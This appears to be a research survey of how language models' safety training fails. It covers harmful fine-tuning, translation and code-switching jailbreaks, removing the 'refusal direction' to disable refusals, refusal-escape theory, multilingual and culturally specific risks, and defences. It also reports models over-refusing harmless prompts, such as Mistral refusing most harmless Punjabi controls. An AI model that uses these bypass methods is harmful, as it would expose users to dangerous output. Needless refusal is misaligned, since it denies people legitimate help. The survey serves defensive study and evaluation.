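If safety depends heavily on a few tokens, a little further training can damage it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four parameter updates and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Harmless data can have a similar but weaker effect. The same model's ASR was 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and 15.4% after training on database queries. Training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. The ASR of Google's Gemma 1.1 7B hardly changed after training on any of the three datasets, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

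In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of harmless training data changes its effect on safety. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi. They fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on this data, then gave each one 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

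The largest relative rise in compliance that the researchers highlight came from Gemma 3 4B. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. When they fine-tuned and tested the same model in English, its compliance stayed almost the same, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the problem.

Fine-tuning in Hindi increased compliance with harmful prompts in one model and reduced it in another. Gemma 3 1B's compliance rose from 16.6% to 42.0% on harmful Hindi prompts and from 30.2% to 76.8% on harmful English ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B fell from 42.3% to 4.8% on harmful Hindi prompts. That drop may not be an improvement in safety, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless prompts, a sign that its general quality had declined.

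Changes in safety didn't reliably match changes in general ability, so a developer can't use an ability test to check whether safety has declined. Hawkins and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters for their main experiments, and their main training setting was fairly aggressive. With a gentler setting, Gemma 3 1B still complied with 43.3% of the Hindi prompts. These figures don't predict what happened to Sarvam AI's models, which are much larger and went through reinforcement learning after training on safety data. The figures are still a good reason to measure safety again after every later training stage, in every language the model supports.

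A developer can also limit the damage during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual training push on each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the token's probabilities before fine-tuning and now, σ is the function from the DPO loss, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the limit at position *t*. At first the two probabilities are equal and the push is unchanged. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, the push falls to about 2% of normal with β = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens. With β = 0.1, their setting for tokens after the fifth, it is still about 89%.

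Training on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's ASR to only 4.6% with this limit, compared with 88.9% without it. The model still learned to summarise dialogues almost as well as it did without the limit, but it improved less at mathematics. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can impose such a limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

### The theory of refusal-escape directions

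Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that some weakness may follow from how language models are built. They treat a prompt as a list of numbers, as a model does internally, and ask which small changes to those numbers would move the model from refusing towards answering. They exclude changes that work by making the request less harmful. They call the remaining changes, which make refusal less likely but leave the harmful meaning intact, refusal-escape directions.

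In their notation, a refusal-escape direction at a prompt *X* is

$$R_Y(X) = P_{\perp}\!\left(J(X)^{*}\,Y\right).$$

*Y* is a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answering from refusing. $J(X)^{*}$ maps it back to the prompt changes that affect it most, and $P_{\perp}$ removes the part that would alter the harmful meaning. If nothing is left, whether the model refuses depends only on the harm in the request, at least for small changes to the prompt.

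A made-up example shows why some attacks are likely to keep working after training. Suppose a model refuses when 3*m* + 0.5*s* is above 2, where *m* measures the harm in a request and *s* measures some feature of its wording. A request with *m* = 1 and *s* = 0 scores 3, so the model refuses. Rewording it until *s* = −3 lowers the score to 1.5, and the model answers, although the harm is the same. To prevent this completely, training would have to reduce the weight on *s* from 0.5 to exactly zero.

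Chen, Liu and Cao prove that removing every escape direction exactly can conflict with keeping the model useful. The same parts of a model process harmful and harmless prompts. Exact removal requires those parts to behave in a particular way on harmful prompts, and usefulness requires them to behave in a particular way on harmless ones. If the two requirements differ in a certain mathematical sense, no single set of parameters can meet both exactly.

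The proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that, near any harmful prompt in the region considered, only certain directions of change affect how the model interprets the harm. The second is that the relevant functions are analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, across a connected region containing both kinds of prompt. An analytic function's values on a small part of such a region determine its values on all of it. For example, a polynomial that is zero throughout a short interval must be zero everywhere. The researchers also assume that certain shared parts of the model are entirely responsible for removing the escape directions.

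The theorem's implications are limited by the word "exactly". A polynomial can be very close to zero on one interval and large on another. Similarly, a model might stay helpful while its escape directions are too weak for an attacker to use. The theorem doesn't show how weak those directions can be made, or how much usefulness the model would lose as a result. In practice, the trade-off can be mild, as when harmless look-alikes removed most of the over-refusal in the WildJailbreak experiments.

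The researchers also examined successful jailbreaks from five attack methods on five open models, with 100 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts for each combination. They moved gradually from one prompt to the other and found that escape directions accounted for most of the shift from refusal to answering. But they defined the harmful meaning with a single direction, fixed separately for each pair. Removing one direction from a space with thousands often leaves most of the movement in place, so this is weak evidence for the theory.

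Besides collecting finished jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues recommend training models so that small changes to a harmful prompt have less effect on whether they refuse. Reducing this sensitivity is a sensible goal even if the theorem's assumptions don't hold exactly.

### Refusing anything unusual can look like robustness

A model can also resist strange-looking attacks by refusing strange-looking prompts in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects. They gave each model every prompt twice, once in plain text and once disguised with altered characters.

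| Refusal rate | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused disguised harmless prompts as often as disguised harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a prompt was harmful. A test that used only the disguised harmful prompts would still rank it first. Mistral refused far more harmful prompts in disguise than in plain text, which suggests it wasn't recognising the requests.

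The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts is more informative than either rate alone. When the researchers followed one model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, its refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts went from 99% to 94%, which was not a statistically clear change. Over the same training, the gap grew from 20 to 46 percentage points. The model had become better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and a test without harmless prompts would not have shown this improvement.

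The exact result depends on the disguise. With a second disguise, Llama refused 59% of harmful prompts and 41% of harmless ones. All four models are small, but the remedy takes little work at any size. A developer that tests disguised attacks can put harmless requests through the same disguise.

### Retraining, deeper objectives and separate classifiers

Repeated rounds of mining are the most direct way to defend against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues compare language models with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed in much the same way. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, worked better. Even for image classifiers, though, this protected only against the kinds of attack searched for during training.

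To make the changes from safety training less shallow, a developer can use recovery training or have the model judge the request before it starts to answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment, then a decision that controls the rest of the response. The effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety no longer depends on a stock refusal phrase. After the decision, the trained and untrained models become similar again, so the trained model may not correct a wrong decision.

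*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues for building safety into pretraining, which Wei and colleagues had also suggested as a way to deal with competing objectives. A developer that has already pretrained a model on trillions of tokens would have to wait until its next model to do this.

Developers can add separate classifiers that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and block what they label as harmful. An attack then has to get past both the model and the classifier, and the developer can update the classifier without retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four such classifiers against prompt injection. Their adaptive search reached an attack success rate above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping less sophisticated attackers.

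Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as capable as the model they protect. For example, a simple classifier can't recognise a harmful request written in an encoding it can't decode. The need for this capability makes good classifiers more expensive to run, especially for a model that works in many languages.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides the best evidence for combining layers. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models to estimate the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or computer security. xAI's Grok 4.5 failed across every field for $58, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would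 cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which can include refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it didn't measure how much each layer contributed. The prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many reusable jailbreaks.

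Sarvam AI could put classifiers around its online service, but people who download the weights and run the model themselves can choose whether to use any. The classifiers would also need the same local knowledge as the judge that was used in training.

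## Whether safety training carries over to other languages

A simple way to try to get past a model's safety training is to ask the same question in another language. Researchers test this with translated prompts, which keep the original's people, places and institutions. The harm also stays the same, so a model that refuses a request in English should ideally refuse it in every language it understands. Harms that change with the culture are a separate problem.

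### The findings of 2023

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training, and sent them to GPT-4. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack had a success rate of 79%, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*).

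Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set still used by researchers, with 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Mustafa and Wu report that prompts in low-resource languages led to harmful output about three times as often as those in high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues considered accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks, because people who simply write in their own language may get less protection.

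*The Language Barrier* (2024) also found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to only about 80% of prompts in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones. A model can therefore be both less safe and less competent in the same language, and the two problems are easy to confuse.

### Different measures, different gaps

Recent tests still find a gap between English and other languages, but the kind of gap differs between models. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B was less safe outside English, refusing 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it was less useful outside English, where it refused between 13.0% and 23.7% of harmless XSTest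 prompts, compared with 6.4% in English.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced usefulness more than in English, and in many of these cases it also gave weaker protection.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Three studies tested Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, a Nigerian language:

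- *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts.
- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found at most eight unsafe answers to 75 prompts.
- *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found an attack success rate (ASR) 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

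Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement, though the prompts and judges also differed. The first study counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, which can include confused but harmless answers. The third study attributes the low attack success rate in Yoruba to poor comprehension, not better safety. A model that can't understand a harmful request often can't fulfil it, and this protection may disappear as the model learns the language.

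GPT-4o Mini had the opposite result in the third study, with attacks succeeding 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rates in the two languages differed by only seven points. Both models are old, but the contrast shows that a large gap isn't inevitable, even in a low-resource language.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* also tested Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Tagalog. Llama gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English prompts, but it gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to the 375 prompts in the five other languages. This rate is far below the 79% from 2023, though both the model and the test had changed. Each of the five languages had between five and eight failures, too few to rank the languages.

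The gap between English and other languages also appears when a program searches for attacks. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), the attack success rate was 40.9% in English, 48.7% in other languages that use the Latin alphabet, and 68.5% in languages that don't. A developer that searches only in English would underestimate the risk in most Indian languages, which are written in non-Latin scripts.

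Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test by several governments, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas tested, especially outside English. The models used to judge the responses add uncertainty, because they disagreed with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

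### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest study covers ten models in 79 languages and appeared in October 2026. A press text that Web Summit (2026) published in January gives its size as 210,000 pairs of a model and a prompt. The main measure is

$$P(\text{unsafe in language } L \mid \text{safe in English}).$$

This measure is the share of prompts answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely after translation. The mean values ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so a safe answer in English was often a poor guide to the answer in another language. The ranking of the models also changed between languages, so it is risky to choose a model for one language because it did well in another.

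Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work, also found differences between language families. Among low-resource languages, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in two African families, Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo, than in Indo-European languages. If the rate in the Indo-European group were 10%, the rate in the African groups would be about 15% to 17%. Hindi and Bengali are Indo-European, but Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are not, so the comparison is of little use for judging India as a whole.

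The conditional measure partly reflects chance, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even within one language. If every answer had a 10% chance of being unsafe, whatever the language, the measure would be 10% for every language, even though none is less safe than English. Running the English prompts twice would show how much of the result comes from chance.

It also leaves out prompts that become safer after translation. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used a similar measure and found that 35 of 259 answers that were safe in English (13.5%) became unsafe in Hausa. Yet one of the three models it tested, a version of Claude, was safer overall in Hausa than in English.

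### When English is the weaker language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of these failures. They collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages, using 61 configurations of 16 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words.

They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "student" is a model and a "correct" answer is a safe one. The theory gives each answer's chance of being safe in terms of four main quantities:

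- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to prompts in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language, after allowing for the other three.

In simplified form,

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta - \gamma - \tau),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. The full version also adjusts for how well each prompt distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, and for models that are unusually strong or weak in one language. As a made-up example, a model with θ = 2 answers a prompt with β = 0 safely 88% of the time in English. In a language with γ = 0.5, this falls to 82%. If the prompt also has τ = 1.5 in that language, it falls to 50%. An overall ASR would mix these effects together.

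Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Several configurations can share one model, so fewer than 22 separate models behave this way. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so any difference between languages is probably small.

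Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts, but only 2.2% of its answers showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were again most vulnerable in English, this time including eight from OpenAI's GPT family. The researchers don't know why this happens.

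Attack success rates also differ between languages in other models. On the translated prompts in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a rate of 11.9% in English and 6.8% in Bengali, while a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had a rate of 4.1% in English and 15.6% in Bengali.

These reversals don't contradict the 79-language study. For example, a model might fail on 22 of 100 prompts in English but only 12 in Bengali. If five of those 12 were safe in English, the conditional measure is 5 out of the 78 prompts that were safe in English, or 6.4%, even though the model is safer overall in Bengali. The conditional measure covers only prompts that become unsafe after translation, so comparing how risky two languages are requires the overall ASR.

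### How much mistranslation matters

Bad translations could make a safe model look unsafe. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail. About 11% had noticeable problems, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a model might have been marked as unsafe for giving harmless advice.

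Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more for the extreme cases. The 50 prompts with the highest τ included six severe mistranslations, when chance alone would have produced about two. A developer should therefore check translations of the prompts with the most surprising results, but better translation alone would not close the gap.

The highest values of τ were more common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. They were also more common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, and in Swahili 34%, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models also gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages, so one rollout per prompt is a poor test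 there.

### The refusal direction

Researchers have also examined what happens inside models when they refuse. Averaging a model's internal activity (a list of numbers for each prompt) over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a direction,

$$r = \overline{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{h}_{\text{harmless}},$$

known as the refusal direction. If researchers remove this direction from the model's activity, the model largely stops refusing. If they add it, the model refuses more.

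*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that a direction calculated from one language could switch off refusals in other languages where the model already refused reliably. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the study, was an exception.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse after she removed the refusal direction for each language.

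| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction had practically no effect on English. The Tajik direction had some effect on English and a considerable effect on Belarusian, but none on Tajik itself. Ivanova concludes that a direction taken from a language in which the model rarely refuses is too weak or noisy to control refusals reliably.

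This is because the model separates harmful from harmless prompts much less clearly in Bashkir and Tajik. On a measure of this separation, where higher is clearer, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. When the two groups of prompts produce nearly the same activity in the model, the difference between their averages contains little information about harm. Some of the signal may also be in later layers. Models process text in successive layers, and the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers after the point where Ivanova measured it.

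Adding the English direction reduced non-refusals from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but the prompts alone seldom trigger a refusal. The experiment used one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova doesn't speak Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik natively, so she checked the translations through related languages.

In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured this weak connection more directly. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction appears in the corresponding direction for another language:

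$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%.$$

A result of 100% means that harmful prompts in language *L* move the model's activity along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do. A negative result means they move it the opposite way. The researchers tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using translations that native speakers had corrected. Results were below 10% for most combinations of language and model, and several were negative. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

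These percentages measure internal activity, not answers, so retaining 5% of the signal doesn't mean that a model refuses 5% of the time. The main figures also come from a single layer, and Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer can vary by language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), safety-related features overlapped across languages mostly in the middle layers, while the safety signal was strongest in the late layers, where English features remained the most isolated.

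### Training in English or in every language

Training experiments test more directly whether safety carries over. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They took two Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed and retrained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on different sets of languages.

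The table shows average ASR in the six lower-resource languages: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Training pairs | ASR, 8B model | ASR, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

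The second and third rows show results for languages that the training left out, and most of the protection carried over to them. English data alone removed about 87% of the larger model's harmful answers in these languages and 94% of the smaller one's. But protection was weaker in some languages than the average suggests. After English-only training, the larger model still had an ASR of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages reduced these to 1.5% and 0.7%.

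Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that the balanced set of 12 languages worked best for both model sizes. Their figures support this for the larger model, but for the smaller one the balanced set was the worst of the four sets in the lower-resource languages. The balanced set also had 12 times as much data as the English set, so the larger model's improvement might come partly from having more data. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs as the English set, divided among the 12 languages.

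They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. Training on English gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) across all the languages, and French also did well, while Latvian and Lithuanian did worst. As in Ivanova's results, safety carried over better from languages the model knew well.

RefusEU is probably a favourable test of transfer. The models had learned to refuse before other developers removed that ability, so retraining may have restored old behaviour as well as teaching new behaviour. The test prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts. Since every training prompt called for a refusal, a low attack success rate doesn't show whether the models still answered harmless questions.

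### Training the parts that languages share

If languages share only part of a model's safety mechanism, a developer could concentrate on strengthening that part. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety neurons", small groups of parameters that matter much more for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones. They identified these neurons separately for each language, then selected those each language shared with English, which made up less than 0.3% of the model's neurons.

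Switching off the shared neurons raised Qwen3 8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 22.1% to 34.0% outside the high-resource languages. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose less when its shared neurons were switched off, from 35.1% to 40.7%. The shared neurons contribute to refusals in these languages, but most of the harmful prompts that failed before still failed without them.

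To strengthen the connection, the researchers trained on 802 English jailbreaks with safe answers, and on translations of both. They updated only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the parameters, so that prompts in other languages would activate more of those neurons.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from separate neurons to pathways, which are connections between safety neurons in successive layers. They compared both methods with ordinary training on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table gives ASR on MultiJail, with an average over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

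| Training method | English | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.5% | 20.3% | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Ordinary SFT | 2.9% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.2% | 23.8% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Shared neurons | 1.6% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Shared pathways | 1.3% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method Sarvam AI describes, hardly changed the average for Gemma and slightly worsened the Bengali result. It reduced the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 34.9% to 25.0%, but slightly worsened the Swahili result. Targeting the shared parts was much more effective on Gemma, and the pathway method was only a little better than the neuron method.

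These falls don't show that safety spreads to untrained languages. The neuron method's training data included Bengali translations, so its Bengali result combines transfer from English with direct training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that strengthening the English neurons should help every language that relies on them, but the benefit depends on how much a new language already shares with English. RefusEU's English-only runs are cleaner evidence of transfer. *How I Aligned Your Model* also reports gains in unseen languages.

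The pathway experiments also give reason to be cautious about the internal evidence. Switching off all the safety pathways for each language raised Qwen3 8B's ASR on another test from 32.5% to 82.7%, but switching off only the small subset shared with English raised it to 91.7%. If each pathway simply added to the model's safety, switching off fewer of them shouldn't raise ASR more. The pathways probably interact in ways that a count of the shared ones doesn't capture.

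### The conditions for transfer

Safety training carries over best when a model already represents harmful and harmless requests differently in the new language. English data can then teach it to refuse in languages it never saw during safety training, as with most of the European languages in RefusEU. When its representations of the two kinds of request are nearly the same, as in Bashkir, training on English examples carries over poorly. Better knowledge of the language would help the model recognise harm but also write competent harmful answers, so a developer who improves that knowledge should add safety data in the language at the same time.

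Sarvam AI's models have one clear advantage in carrying safety training over to other languages, because a substantial share of their pretraining text was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The company evaluated general ability in 22 languages, and safety training is most likely to transfer poorly to the other 12. Even in the first ten, a fluent model can still give unsafe answers, and later fine-tuning can weaken protection in one language but not in another.

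A useful test would therefore cover each of the 22 languages separately, with several rollouts per prompt and both harmful and harmless prompts. It would also need to check that the model understood each prompt, so that a confused answer doesn't count as a refusal or a successful attack.

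## Risks that depend on a country or culture

Translating a prompt leaves its harm the same, but some harms exist only in certain places, or go unnoticed by anyone who doesn't know the place. A culturally specific risk scenario is a request whose harm a model can recognise only with knowledge of local history, law, social groups or language use.

### Four kinds of local risk

This definition covers four situations, which call for different kinds of knowledge:

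- A common harm can have a local target. Fraud is harmful everywhere, but in South Korea it may exploit *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *XL-SafetyBench*. In India, it may involve Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.
- A harm can come from local history. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed people they mistook for kidnappers. An invented warning about strangers could therefore put lives at risk there, though elsewhere it might look like ordinary safety advice.
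- An act can be harmful or illegal in one country and acceptable in another. The question about which clinic will reveal the sex of a fetus is one example. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) give another in *Pluralis v0.1*: packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries but can break the law in Singapore, Taiwan and India.
- Slang, script or mixed languages can hide a harmful meaning. An everyday word may be an insult to a particular caste or ethnic group. People may also type Hindi in Roman letters and switch to English halfway through a sentence.

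General safety training probably helps most when a local risk is a form of a common harm. A model that has learned to refuse fraud may refuse to help with a *jeonse* scam without knowing much about Korean housing, because the user is still trying to steal. A request involving the kidnapping rumour doesn't reveal a harmful aim in this way.

Attacks are more likely to succeed when a prompt mixes languages, even if the harm itself is familiar. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* cites an experiment on ten models in which prompts that switched between languages raised attack success by nearly 47% over English-only prompts.

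### Why automated red-teaming misses them

An automated search finds a local failure only if it covers the subject, produces a realistic prompt and gets a harmful answer that the judge flags as harmful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of 100,000 prompts concern a local harm. If 20 of those are realistic and 10 of the 20 draw a harmful answer, the developer gets only 10 training examples even with a perfect judge. If the judge flags three of the 10 answers, the developer gets three.

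The first obstacle is that the list of harms can omit local ones. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, criticises BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, for taking its nine categories from American society and leaving out caste. A developer who built the list from those categories would never tell the attacker to write about caste. Agreement between countries can also be a poor basis for the list. According to Parrish and colleagues, global safety tests filter out items on which regions disagree, and these include many local risks.

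If the list includes a local harm, the attacker model still has to write a prompt that a local user might send. The African study notes that automated attackers lack the cultural norms and idioms needed to write one.

The judge may then miss the harm. Parrish and colleagues built a panel of judge models for local risks in six Asia-Pacific countries and tuned its instructions on ratings by local people. On systems that seldom gave harmful answers, the panel still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters found.

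A judge that works well in one setting can also do worse in another. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three judge models with human ratings. The best panel for English prompts about the United States had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts, but 0.75 on Korean versions set in Korea. F1 penalises both missed harms and false alarms.

When the attacker learns by reinforcement learning, a judge's mistake loses more than one training example. If an attack draws a harmful answer but the judge lacks information about the local law and scores the attack as unsuccessful, training makes similar attacks rarer, so the search is less likely to find that kind of failure again.

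### Indian risks in 12 languages

For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about Indian society and had native speakers translate them into 12 languages, for 6,000 in all. The subjects include caste, religious hatred, political manipulation and false health claims. Of the 500 prompts, 125 are harmless controls. Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

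Overall, 18.7% of the answers were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. xAI's Grok-3 gave unsafe answers about 1% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 7B did so about half the time. Many of the refusals were responses to harmless prompts. Mistral 7B, for example, refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi.

In the study's best-known result, the same model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds because agreement across all 12 languages is a strict test. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). A safe answer in 11 languages and a refusal in the twelfth also counts as disagreement, though neither is harmful. By a looser measure, in 63.3% of cases where the English answer to a harmful prompt was labeled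 harmful, a majority of the answers to that prompt were too.

In one of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's examples, GPT-4o labelled answers to a question about whether Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranking caste group, are superior to other castes. It labelled the answers unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that users could get round safety controls by switching languages. But the result is hard to interpret, because a safe label in Odia could mean that the model answered better in Odia or that GPT-4o missed a problem. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately well with those of bilingual human reviewers (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

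IndicSafe covers harms that come from Indian history much better than HarmBench does. It is weaker on slang and wordplay because its prompts were first written in English. Translators replaced or dropped prompts that depended on very local idioms, legal systems or satire.

### Moving a threat to another country

In ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues separated the effects of language and national setting. It has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. For each of the 670 tasks that mention particular places or institutions, they prepared four versions, covering every combination of setting (American or Korean) and language (English or Korean). For the Korean setting, native Korean speakers replaced American agencies, people and sites with comparable Korean ones and kept the harmful aim.

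Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer. The answer's risk score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains detail *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is a weight from 1 to 3 for how dangerous that detail is. A safe refusal scores 0. If an answer contains details with weights of 1 and 2 but leaves out one with a weight of 3, it scores 3/6, or 50%.

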